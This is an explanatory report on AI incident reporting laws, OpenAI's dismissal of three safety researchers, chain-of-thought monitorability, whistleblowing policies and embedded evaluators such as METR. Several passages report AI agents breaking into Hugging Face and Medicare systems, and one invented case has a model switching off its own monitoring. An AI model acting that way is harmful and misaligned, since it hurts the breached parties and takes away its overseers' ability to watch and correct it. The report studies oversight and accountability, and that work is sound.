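If SB 53 applied, OpenAI had until 4 August to report. It may have done so without the public knowing, because California exempts these reports from public records requests. The law is less likely to cover the Medicare breach, since nothing in the published timeline suggests the agent was deceiving OpenAI.

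The European category of a "serious cybersecurity breach" seems closer to both events, but the EU's AI Act excludes models used only for research or prototyping before they reach the market. METR attributed about 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack to the research prototype and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale. A European duty to report could therefore depend on the GPT-5.6 Sol agents. The European Commission also could not enforce the rules until August 2026, after that attack had ended.

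If all three sets of rules had covered the Medicare case from 12 August, New York's deadline would have been 15 August, the EU's 17 August and California's 27 August. OpenAI would have missed all three, the last by two weeks.

A company could meet all these deadlines without telling the victim, because the reports go to regulators. Hospitals in England, by contrast, have a duty of candour to the patients they harm. California's deadline also runs only from when the company discovers an incident. The 55 days before OpenAI noticed the Medicare breach would not have counted towards it, and no deadline applies to incidents a developer misses because it never searches its old transcripts.

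### Australia's response

No Australian rule required OpenAI to report its agent's break-in. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to parliament that notification was voluntary and said they would welcome a legal duty to notify, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. On 10 November the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, accepted all 18 recommendations of a government review and promised a regulator that could impose significant penalties.

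The recommendation on reporting is softer than the headlines suggest. Under it, the government would "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that it creates no duty and sets no start date. Albanese plans to introduce legislation in 2027. HeadTopics reports that companies that come forward promptly can expect some protection from penalties. That would give them a reason to report early, provided companies that report late aren't protected too.

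The government published the review's recommendations but not its findings. Much of the detailed timeline of the Medicare case, including how long the email went unread, comes from almost 100 pages of messages that a minister tabled in parliament on 23 November, after Senator Fatima Payman asked for them.

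## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, October 2026

On 1 October 2026, five weeks after METR published its report on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's main technical contact for METR's inquiry. The others were Mikita Balesni, who had also helped to investigate the attack, and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information. The three deny it and believe the company dismissed them because of their work on safety.

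### What the three had argued for

Since late 2024 OpenAI has offered reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers can read the chain of thought for signs that a model is planning something it shouldn't, and OpenAI's staff used it to work out what the agents had been doing at Hugging Face. In 2025, before joining OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper arguing that companies should preserve this way of seeing how a model makes decisions. Wang was a co-author, along with leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

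Developers could lose that view by building models that do more of their thinking in internal numbers and less in words. This might make a model more capable, so each company has a reason to do it before its competitors.

In the summer of 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. According to the *Wall Street Journal* account that the Hindustan Times reprinted, Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI discussion channel with about two dozen members, including the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal, which he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He says that OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it, and that he then shared a version with the company's secrets removed.

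Korbak had warned colleagues for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' thinking. During METR's inquiry he wrote to Greenblatt, one of the investigators, on OpenAI's messaging system and on the encrypted app Signal. Wang's main concern was speed. The three credit her with coining "pacing", the word used in July's open letter.

They were also blunt in public. The blogger thezvi quotes a post in which Balesni, identifying himself as an OpenAI employee, put the chance that AI kills all humans above 10%. Korbak wrote that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy to be allowed to say so.

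### From a press report to the dismissals

On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the reporting "confused", though he too warned against a race towards models that nobody can monitor. Two days later OpenAI released Astra, which the company's own paper described as harder to monitor, according to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a commentary by advocates for AI whistleblowers.

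Within weeks, OpenAI told staff it was investigating the leak. It had other reasons to worry about its secrets. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* mentions the recent arrest of a Saudi national for allegedly bugging sensitive meetings at the company.

OpenAI's security investigators called in Balesni, Korbak and Wang, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' Signal chats with him. The investigators found that some of the researchers had turned on Signal's option to delete messages automatically after a set time.

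About a week later OpenAI summoned the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them. Korbak wrote that the company's head of safety told him OpenAI no longer trusted him, and that a guard then took his badge and walked him out. He learned only then that the other two had also lost their jobs.

*The Wall Street Journal* reported the story the same day. Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* notes that OpenAI's spokesperson confirmed that three people had left for breaking its rules on "accessing and handling sensitive company information", but did not name them or the outside organisation involved.

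### The open letter and OpenAI's reply

The three published their letter on 8 October. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* lists the recipients as OpenAI's board members and three bodies that advise on or oversee safety. The researchers urged the company to keep its promise to bring in outside safety auditors, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to let its safety staff keep talking openly with outside experts. They also asked for clear rules on these conversations, so that colleagues wouldn't have to guess what was allowed.

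Most of the letter is conciliatory. The three researchers wrote that they had been free to disagree openly, and that this was "part of what made OpenAI special". They denied being the source for The Information's article. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that they also said they had coordinated with board members and top executives when dealing with outsiders.

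OpenAI's research leaders responded on 9 October that the investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), which printed their statement in full. They added that the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and was finalising contracts with outside assessors. One of the leaders had already told staff that the company "strongly" agreed with the recommendations but, as thezvi points out, OpenAI would have expressed support for such modest requests whether or not it meant it.

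### The two accounts, claim by claim

| Point in dispute | OpenAI | The three researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | They broke clear policies on sensitive information | The stated reasons are a pretext for removing people who put safety first |
| Confidential information | They mishandled it, and broke policy more than once | They never shared any outside the company |
| Contact with outsiders | The misconduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluator | The contact was part of their jobs, and senior people knew about it |
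| Signal | The company had not approved it, but its use was not the only reason | Disappearing messages are basic security practice in Silicon Valley |
| The executive's email | The access itself was not the problem | Wang opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it |
| Explanation | Employment matters should generally stay private | They received no written account of what they had mishandled |
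| Raising concerns | The company encourages it | Former colleagues are now afraid to do it |

OpenAI's claim that using Signal broke its rules is compatible with Korbak's claim that security-minded people use it everywhere. The two sides directly disagree about whether he shared confidential information. Even there, they may mean different things by "confidential", because Korbak's job was to help METR study confidential records. His denial presumably means that he shared nothing he wasn't authorised to share. If so, the dispute is over what he was authorised to share, and he says he was given no details of what he had said or when.

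Balesni's case raises a similar difficulty. He says he removed sensitive details from his material before passing it on. But the safety concern and the trade secret were both about how the next models would think, and if an OpenAI employee proposes that companies avoid a certain design, a well-informed reader may guess that OpenAI is considering it. An engineer guarding the design could think the proposal gave away a great deal, while Balesni could honestly think it contained no secrets.

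OpenAI is not alone in wanting to protect its designs. When Anthropic gave METR staff wide access to its systems in October, it told its own employees not to share model architectures with METR because it considered the risk of a leak too high.

Greenblatt told the *Journal* that he never shares confidential information with reporters and was not The Information's source. The investigators seem to have suspected that the researchers gave him information and that he passed it to the press. The researchers deny giving him anything they shouldn't have. Even if Greenblatt told reporters nothing, OpenAI could still have dismissed the researchers for what they told him. METR, which has since hired him, declined to comment on the dismissals.

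### Wang's email access

Wang says OpenAI gave her a different reason, telling her it was dismissing her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports her explanation that she had once needed the inbox for work and couldn't get the IT department to remove her access afterwards, though she had first asked almost a year earlier. In September she opened a sensitive message addressed to the executive. She says she did so by mistake, reported it immediately and showed it to nobody.

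OpenAI's spokeswoman later said the company had no problem with the access itself. She may have meant that the company objected only to Wang using the permission, not to her still having it. Or she may have meant that opening the emails was acceptable too, in which case the reason Wang says she was given in her exit meeting would have little substance. Server records would show how often Wang had opened the inbox, and whether it was closer to twice in a year, which would support her account of accidental clicks, or forty times, which would be hard to explain.

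### What is public, and what would settle it

Outsiders have almost no evidence except statements. Neither side has published any message that shows whether there was a breach, and OpenAI has not released its investigation's findings or the policy it says the researchers broke. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes the company as having found a "pattern of misconduct", without details.

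OpenAI's records could settle much of the dispute. The company holds the messages that Korbak and Balesni sent on its system, and any written permission for them to talk to Greenblatt. It should also have notes of who decided on the dismissals and when. A note from August in which an executive complained about Balesni's campaign would support the researchers. It would support OpenAI if the first mention of dismissal came after the phone checks and concerned a specific disclosure.

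The Signal chats are a harder problem because some of the messages were set to disappear and are gone from both phones. OpenAI may therefore be unable to prove what the researchers told Greenblatt, and the researchers may be unable to prove that it was harmless. Someone could use disappearing messages to hide a leak or to protect sensitive conversations from hackers, and investigators can't tell which from the setting alone.

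OpenAI has some good reasons for its silence. A detailed public accusation could expose the company to a defamation suit, harm the three researchers' careers or reveal the secret it was protecting. It could still write to the researchers privately, as Balesni has invited it to do. OpenAI and the researchers could also agree to let an independent lawyer read the evidence and publish a short finding. Without some such step, the public can't judge who is right, because the accusation lacks details and nobody can test the denial.

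### Leopold Aschenbrenner, April 2024

OpenAI had dismissed safety staff over alleged leaks before. In April 2024 it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, who was on a team working to keep future AI systems under control, and Pavel Izmailov, who had also spent time on that team. Woo and Palazzolo, in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*, could not establish what the two had leaked. The dismissals followed an internal investigation, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*.

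Aschenbrenner gave his side that June. According to thezvi's summary in *OpenAI #8*, he had written a memo criticising OpenAI's cybersecurity and got no response. After a major security incident he sent the memo to the board, and the company reprimanded him for it. By his account, OpenAI then searched for a reason to dismiss him and settled on a document he had shared with three outside researchers for comment. He called it harmless brainstorming that contained nothing confidential. He had also declined to sign the November 2023 staff letter demanding the board's resignation. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* found that several other safety researchers who later left had apparently not signed it either.

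Aschenbrenner also told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that OpenAI had explicitly given the security memo as the reason it fired him instead of warning him. If he remembers correctly, this is much stronger evidence of motive than anything public in the 2026 case, because it would be an admission by the company. OpenAI told *The New York Times* in July 2024 that it appreciated the concerns he had raised, that they had not led to his departure, and that it disagreed with many of his later claims.

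### The executive who opposed "adult mode", January 2026

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed its plan for an "adult mode" that would allow sexual conversations with ChatGPT. Sayidali and colleagues write that the dismissal came within weeks of her objecting to the launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to those concerns and that it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

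A discrimination complaint is easier to investigate than an unspecified breach of trust because there is a complainant and an accusation the executive can answer. But a company also has to act on a credible complaint, even if the accused person has recently objected to a product. The published facts don't show whether this complaint was credible.

Girish Sastry, a former OpenAI employee, saw a pattern in such cases of vague explanations that the company expects people to forget. Several similar cases are stronger evidence than one, but to weigh them, outsiders need to know how many dismissals to expect anyway. If OpenAI dismissed 1% of its staff for misconduct each year, for example, about three of the 330 employees who signed the July letter on pacing AI would lose their jobs within a year without any retaliation. A list of critics who lost their jobs therefore proves little by itself, especially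 since the press seldom reports other dismissals. Such a rate wouldn't explain, however, why OpenAI dismissed three prominent safety researchers in the same hour.

### How courts test for pretext

In most of the United States, including California, a company may dismiss people for any reason that the law doesn't forbid. Lying about the reason isn't generally illegal in itself, but it may help to show that the real reason was a forbidden one, such as a protected disclosure.

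Employers rarely write down that they are retaliating, so courts work from indirect evidence. The usual federal method comes from a Supreme Court case about racial discrimination, *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973). The employee first shows that she did something the law protects, that her employer then harmed her, and that there is some evidence linking the two. The employer must then give a lawful reason for its action. If it does, she must persuade the court that this reason is a pretext for retaliation.

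To judge that, courts look at several kinds of evidence:

- **Timing.** A dismissal soon after a complaint is suspicious, but less so if something else happened in between that could explain it.
- **Consistency.** An employer that gives one reason in the exit meeting and an incompatible one in court may have invented both.
- **Comparable staff.** If colleagues who did the same thing but never complained kept their jobs, the complaint probably made the difference.
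- **Procedure.** An employer that skips its own normal steps, such as a warning or a hearing, may have decided on the outcome beforehand.

An honest mistake usually isn't pretext. If a manager fired an engineer for leaking a design, and sincerely but wrongly believed the engineer had done it, the stated reason was the real one, even if the result was unfair.

The outcome can also depend on who has to prove what. California's rule favours whistleblowers, and the state's Supreme Court confirmed it in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022). Wallen Lawson, who sold paint for PPG, reported that his supervisor had told him to mix unpopular colours wrongly so that a shop would have to sell them off cheaply. PPG later dismissed him, citing poor performance. The court held that a whistleblower has to show only that the report was probably a contributing factor in the dismissal, and need not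 prove that the company's stated reason was false. The company must then prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

Suppose a judge finds that Korbak's warnings contributed to his dismissal, but sees a 60% chance that OpenAI would have dismissed him over the Signal messages anyway. Korbak would lose if he had to prove that he would have kept his job had he not given the warnings, but he would win under the Californian rule because 60% falls well short of clear and convincing evidence.

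### Applying the test to the three researchers

The three would first have to show that the law protected what they did. Balesni was campaigning for an industry standard, and nobody has suggested that OpenAI's designs were illegal. If his advocacy doesn't count as a protected disclosure under any statute, OpenAI could have dismissed him for it openly.

If it does count, the timing is consistent with both sides' accounts. OpenAI dismissed Balesni within about two months of his proposal, and Korbak within five weeks of an embarrassing report he had helped METR produce. Koch stresses two other dates. On 12 September, Altman had promised to give outside evaluators wide access, and two days before the dismissals, OpenAI's president had signed a White House accord with a similar commitment. These dates make the decision look hypocritical but are weak evidence of the motive, since a company planning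 to punish its critics would have had reason to pick a quieter week. But the press leak also came between the advocacy and the dismissals. The three had been outspoken for months without losing their jobs, and OpenAI had put Korbak on the METR team despite his complaints about METR's access. It lost trust in them only after it began looking for a leaker.

OpenAI has given the same general reason, mishandled information, since the first day, but the details have varied more. Korbak says his managers mentioned only the way he communicated with METR, whereas the company told NPR that the problem went beyond work with an outside evaluator. It has also played down both specific reasons that became public, saying that Signal wasn't the only issue and that Wang's access wasn't the problem. A court might conclude that OpenAI is revealing its reasons gradually to protect people's privacy, or that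 it is still looking for a reason that holds up.

OpenAI's lawyers could also question whether the researchers' account is consistent. Korbak wrote on 8 October that he had received no details of what he had done, but he and Balesni later said that OpenAI's leaders had cited their disappearing messages. The statements are compatible if "the way I communicated" meant the messaging app and Korbak still didn't know which messages had caused offence.

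Evidence about how OpenAI treated comparable staff could be the most useful, but none is public. OpenAI's investigators questioned other employees, and it would help to know whether any of them used Signal with outsiders and kept their jobs. Korbak's remark about Silicon Valley suggests many people at OpenAI use disappearing messages. Sutskever sent his 2023 memo about Altman by disappearing email, but that is a weak comparison because he was writing to the company's own board. The best comparison would be an engineer with no record of safety advocacy who messaged a contractor in the same way.

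The three apparently had no warning and no chance to answer a written charge. OpenAI says it is "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes, so a court would ask why Wang's email and Korbak's choice of app didn't qualify. However, companies that think they have found a leak often dismiss people suddenly, because someone with a grievance and access to their systems could do more damage.

Balesni has raised the possibility that OpenAI made an honest mistake. He wrote on X that part of him would prefer to think it was "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep". If so, OpenAI may have treated him unjustly without retaliating against him.

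### Whether colleagues have fallen silent

Korbak told the *Journal* that former colleagues were now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outside organisations. *The Hans India* quotes Wang's worry that staff "will be too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, also expected a chilling effect and warned employees that they could be dismissed at any moment.

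All of this comes from people who had left. The three have an interest in showing that their dismissals did harm, and they were passing on what unnamed colleagues had told them. But frightened employees are unlikely to give their names to a newspaper, so the best available evidence was bound to be second-hand. In the first days after the letter, thezvi noticed that nobody at OpenAI had commented on it. The staff may have been scared, but they may also have been told not to discuss a personnel matter, or have known too little to say anything useful.

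OpenAI could measure the effect better than anyone outside, either by comparing the number of safety reports before and after 1 October or by letting an outside body survey its safety teams anonymously. Korbak's cheerful remark about being allowed to criticise the company is also a rough baseline, since anyone can check whether staff who used to post such things in public have stopped.

As with Google DeepMind's ban on criticism, the dismissals could silence people even if nobody intended that. A colleague who works with METR doesn't know which rule Korbak is supposed to have broken, so she can't tell whether her own messages are safe. If OpenAI published exact rules for outside contacts, as the three requested, careful employees would have much less to fear, even if the company said nothing more about the dismissals. No such rules had become public by the end of October.

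The researchers' fear that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to abandon outside evaluators had not come true by then either. Later in October the company announced that it had run a trial with researchers from METR and Redwood inside its offices, though METR said OpenAI had removed some of the findings it could share.

### The response in Congress

Within hours of the first report, Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, said, "Looks like they're firing whistleblowers," and promised to demand transparency from OpenAI. By the end of the month, twenty House Democrats had asked Altman to protect whistleblowers at the company, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). They also wanted OpenAI to maintain its pause on its most advanced models until independent oversight existed.

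House Democrats were in the minority, so they could ask for OpenAI's records but couldn't compel the company to produce them. A lawsuit could force the company to disclose them, because each side can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. Much of what is known about Altman's dismissal in 2023 came out this way two years later, in a lawsuit about something else. No lawsuit by the three researchers had become public by the end of October.

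## Internal reporting policies and outside evaluators

In January 2026, almost nine months before it dismissed the three safety researchers, OpenAI published a 13-page policy on how staff can raise concerns. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called it the most comprehensive from any frontier developer. The initiative, known as AIWI, is a non-profit that advises staff at AI companies and campaigns for better reporting systems. At the time, Anthropic had published a policy for only one kind of complaint, and Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not yet published theirs. In October, Anthropic announced that its staff could talk to outside evaluators working in its offices.

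### How OpenAI handles a report

In its *Raising Concerns Policy*, OpenAI (2026) invites reports from employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company. They can go to a manager, HR, the legal department or the compliance team, or use the Integrity Line, a hotline where they can stay anonymous and still exchange messages with the compliance team. OpenAI forbids retaliation and tells staff that they may report to a government body at any time without informing the company.

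How OpenAI responds depends on the type of complaint. Misconduct means a breach of the law or of company policy, or a danger to health and safety at work. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report of misconduct within two working days. It then checks for conflicts of interest, gathers documents, interviews people and normally sends the reporter an update within 30 days. About a month after some cases, including those about retaliation, it may check whether the reporter has suffered for speaking up.

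OpenAI counts any good-faith worry that its technology could harm someone as an "AI safety concern", even if nobody has broken a rule. Ines, the tester in the invented case, could report her concern about the model inside the company without showing that anything illegal had happened. But OpenAI doesn't formally investigate these concerns. Compliance and technical experts check whether the right people made the decision with enough information. They can close the matter or pass it to senior leaders, an internal safety group or the board's safety committee. The two-day and 30-day targets appear only in the section on misconduct.

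If Ines reported the nine runs in which the model switched off its monitoring, Compliance would ask whether her manager had the authority to widen the model's access and whether he knew about the runs. If both were true, Compliance could close the case without deciding whether she was right. This limit is partly sensible, because a compliance officer is poorly placed to overrule engineers on a forecast. But Ines's complaint is that her manager has the authority and the information and is still making a bad decision. As AIWI notes, the policy has no appeal process and no direct route to the board's safety committee for someone who disagrees with the outcome.

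Mira Murati's allegation that Altman misled her about a safety review would probably now count as suspected misconduct, because OpenAI includes intentional breaches of its safety policies in that category. Investigators report their findings to "the appropriate manager", and OpenAI "may" notify the board's audit committee if the allegations are serious. The chief executive has no manager except the board, yet the policy has no separate procedure for complaints about senior leaders.

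OpenAI's examples of misconduct also include leaks to the media and "using non-approved communication channels". Staff therefore had some notice of the rule OpenAI later cited against the three researchers for using Signal, although the policy doesn't name the approved apps. In a statement published with the policy, OpenAI (2026) said current and former employees still may not reveal trade secrets, except in protected disclosures.

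AIWI had sent OpenAI criticisms of the company's earlier three-page policy. AIWI found that the new version at least partly met 8 of its 13 recommendations, though OpenAI said it had begun the revision before receiving AIWI's comments. One of AIWI's remaining doubts is whether staff could enforce the ban on retaliation in court. An internal promise may not override a US employer's usual right to dismiss people at will unless the company makes that promise binding.

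### Anthropic's narrower policy

Anthropic published its policy in December 2025. It covers suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's own rules for managing dangerous capabilities. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), Anthropic deals with other misconduct under internal policies that were not yet public. The two companies' published terms compare like this:

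| | OpenAI, January 2026 | Anthropic, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Employees, interns, contractors and other service providers | Employees and board members, and apparently research partners |
| Subjects | Misconduct, and any good-faith safety concern | Breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy |
| Anonymity | Yes, through the Integrity Line | Yes, through a reporting tool called NAVEX |
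| Who receives reports | Managers, Compliance and other departments; board committees only if staff escalate the matter | The Responsible Scaling Officer, or the president if the report concerns that officer |
| Retaliation | OpenAI forbids it and may dismiss people for it | Anthropic treats these internal reports as legally protected |
| Published results | None | None, though Anthropic promises internal and external reviews of compliance |

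Anthropic's policy sends complaints to its Responsible Scaling Officer, who will understand them quickly. In December 2025 the officer was Jared Kaplan, one of the company's founders. But he would be judging whether the company had broken rules he was there to uphold, and the alternative recipient was also a senior executive.

The reporting policy's coverage also changes whenever Anthropic edits its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it completely rewrote in February 2026 and amended three times by the end of May. If a new version weakens a promise, an employee who sees the company ignore the old one no longer has a breach to report. At OpenAI, she could still raise the same conduct as a safety concern.

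In March 2026 Anthropic posted an updated reporting policy with more channels and a way for employees to ask informally about a possible breach. This should help people who are unsure whether something is a breach, because they can ask before accusing anyone. Breaches can also be small; one of several lapses Anthropic disclosed in 2024 was finishing a set of evaluations three days late.

### The campaign to publish policies

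In July 2025 AIWI asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the French developer Mistral to publish their internal reporting policies. AIWI's campaign page, *AI Companies*, sorts the six by how much they disclose. All six had disclosed that they had a policy, but only OpenAI had published its policy, in October 2024, after the scandal over its exit papers. None had published data on outcomes, such as how many reports it received or how many of the people who made them later left.

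Anthropic's partial policy, released in December 2025, was the first addition to the published policies. In late January 2026, AIWI still listed Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as not having published theirs. Its list the previous month had also included Mistral, and noted that some of these companies had released fragments of their policies.

xAI's reason for keeping its policy private, as recorded in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), was that it applied only to xAI employees. That is a weak reason, because employees themselves may benefit from publication. One insider told AIWI that it "feels uncomfortable" to ask about the company's procedures. According to another, managers would automatically learn if someone had attended training on internal reporting. Anyone can read a policy on a public website without being noticed.

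AIWI also argues that companies lose nothing by publishing their reporting procedures, which contain no trade secrets. As evidence that companies can publish results too, it cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, 54% of which published statistics on whistleblowing cases. An evaluation of more than 70 companies in the Netherlands ranked Google among the bottom three for the quality of its whistleblowing system.

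The number of internal reports a company receives is hard to interpret on its own. A company that received two reports in a year may have had few problems, or its employees may have been afraid to report them. Publishing how many reporters stayed anonymous, and how many were still employed there a year later, would help readers judge which explanation is more likely.

### Grades for documents

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded companies' safety policies more broadly. It scored 12 companies' published plans for managing catastrophic risks against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, the Canadian developer Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

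The median score for governance, the category that includes risk culture and speaking up, was 20%. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. The median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was also zero, though Anthropic scored 75%.

Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company adopting the best practice found among its peers on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. But they graded documents, so a company could reach that score by copying the relevant passages without changing how anyone works. A company whose engineers speak up freely would score nothing for it if the practice wasn't written down. The researchers acknowledge that written commitments may not reflect practice, and that they scored whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was. Written commitments still have some value, because staff can quote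 them when the company breaks them.

The AI Safety Index, from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, relies partly on what companies report about themselves. In the institute's questionnaire for the November 2025 edition, *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), OpenAI pointed to its public policy. Anthropic and xAI said theirs were private, and the Chinese developer Z.ai preferred not to answer, which let it skip the whole section. AIWI used data from the index when it assessed OpenAI's earlier policy, so the two groups' findings are not fully independent.

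### What staff think of the channels

AIWI has also interviewed current and former employees and contractors at frontier developers. It reports that a large share did not know about or understand their company's reporting system. In its anonymous survey, one person expected that using official channels "would likely result in subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation".

The campaign page omits AIWI's sample size, percentages and recruitment method, so this evidence can't show how common such distrust is. People who answer a whistleblowing group's questions are probably more worried than their colleagues. They are also more likely to have looked into their company's reporting channels, so if they know little about them, other staff may know even less.

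OpenAI's policy gives weak protection against the subtle consequences people fear. It counts isolating someone who complained as retaliation, but excludes "honest feedback or performance management". A manager who resented Ines's report could give her a lukewarm review, and she would have to show that it wasn't honest.

AIWI advises insiders to consult an independent lawyer before making a serious report. It cites a figure that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC happened to people who had first reported internally. This figure overstates the risk of reporting internally, because most people start there. About 75% of those who won SEC rewards in 2021 had first reported internally. If reporting internally and going straight to the regulator were equally risky, about three-quarters of the retaliation would still fall on people who had started internally. The gap between 75% and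 95% may reflect a real difference in risk, since a company can't easily punish someone for a report it doesn't know about, but people who win rewards are an unusual comparison group.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Staff who distrust the official channels may be able to raise concerns with embedded evaluators, if their company hosts them. These are outside safety assessors whose access to the company's systems and staff is similar to an employee's. Most evaluators have much less access, and Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write that they often get limited access to models, limited information and little time.

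On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees company computers, office space and access to internal tools. Their access is roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that, except for a few categories of information, Anthropic's employees may share information with the METR employees as they would with a colleague who works on risks from misaligned models.

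If Ines worked at Anthropic, this would remove several of her obstacles. She could tell METR about the nine runs without breaking her non-disclosure agreement. METR's staff have the expertise to understand the logs and might be able to open them themselves, in which case they wouldn't have to take her word for what they show. They could publish what they found. They couldn't stop her manager from widening the model's access, but he would know that outsiders were watching.

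Anthropic compared the arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Unlike those examiners, who are there by law, METR is inside Anthropic because the company invited it.

### What staff may tell METR

Employees may not share customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Architecture means a model's design, including how it reasons, so the exclusion overlaps with what worried Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak at OpenAI. An Anthropic employee with the same worry could presumably tell METR that a new model's written reasoning had become less informative, but might not be allowed to explain why. METR could still test how well the written reasoning predicted what the model did.

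Reports differ on how much the agreement excludes. NDTV describes all model architecture as off limits, while CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* refers to "certain model architecture details". The narrower exclusion would let staff discuss more, provided they knew which details it covered.

Because the exclusion for privileged information covers confidential communications with lawyers, METR might see Ines's logs but not the lawyers' conclusions if Anthropic's lawyers ran the inquiry into her report. AIWI raises a related problem at OpenAI, whose policy does not rule out claiming privilege over discussions of a staff report.

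Anthropic defines these categories, but employees have to apply them during a conversation. An employee who misjudges the boundary risks her job, and the three OpenAI researchers lost theirs in a dispute partly about what they could tell outsiders. A company could reduce the risk by answering questions about the boundary in writing beforehand and by promising not to punish honest mistakes.

Employees may also want to talk to METR without their manager finding out. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. If METR interviewed 40 people, the company would struggle to work out who had mentioned the nine runs. But AI companies and evaluators are also discussing having company employees watch the embedded teams at work (The Indian Express, *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*), and few people would report their manager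 in front of an observer.

METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, the strictest of which keeps information from most of METR's own staff. These rules mainly protect what developers share. A developer's employee who speaks to METR also needs assurance that METR won't reveal their identity to the developer.

### Who controls what evaluators publish

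In September 2026 Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication as of 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that its past evaluators had controlled their own conclusions. OpenAI said it did not seek to approve the full text of reports.

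Under its agreement with METR, Anthropic can't veto a report. It can require METR to remove information in narrow categories defined in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. OpenAI said its standard practice is to remove confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions. That leaves OpenAI more discretion, since a company can treat almost anything about its work as confidential.

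METR is the only evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers and can publish without the company's approval. Evaluators in the middle tier can too, but they get less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in the lowest tier, is reviewing part of Anthropic's August risk report and needs approval to publish. Anthropic will then consider giving it more access and freedom. Starting small is a reasonable way to build trust, but it gives a new evaluator a motive to avoid annoying the company.

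Experts have criticised Anthropic and OpenAI for choosing their own evaluators. Anthropic partly addressed this in April 2026 by giving its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, the power to approve its choice of external reviewers for its risk reports. METR's *Updates* records about $71 million in funding commitments over six months, so METR relies less on any single company's money than a small contractor would. It still depends on the companies for access.

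The companies have some reason to fear leaks. In August METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key for using public AI models and had later probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive, but it is an obvious target because it holds several competitors' secrets.

### What the redactions hide

An evaluator who has read a company's full report can tell the public whether a redaction matters. In October 2025, METR (2025) compared the full and public versions of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models and judged the redactions justified on balance. METR also saw five passages that the public could not see when it reviewed a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

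In spring 2026 METR assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, no redacted information from any of the four companies was important to its conclusions. Readers have to trust METR on this, but that is better than trusting the company that made the redactions.

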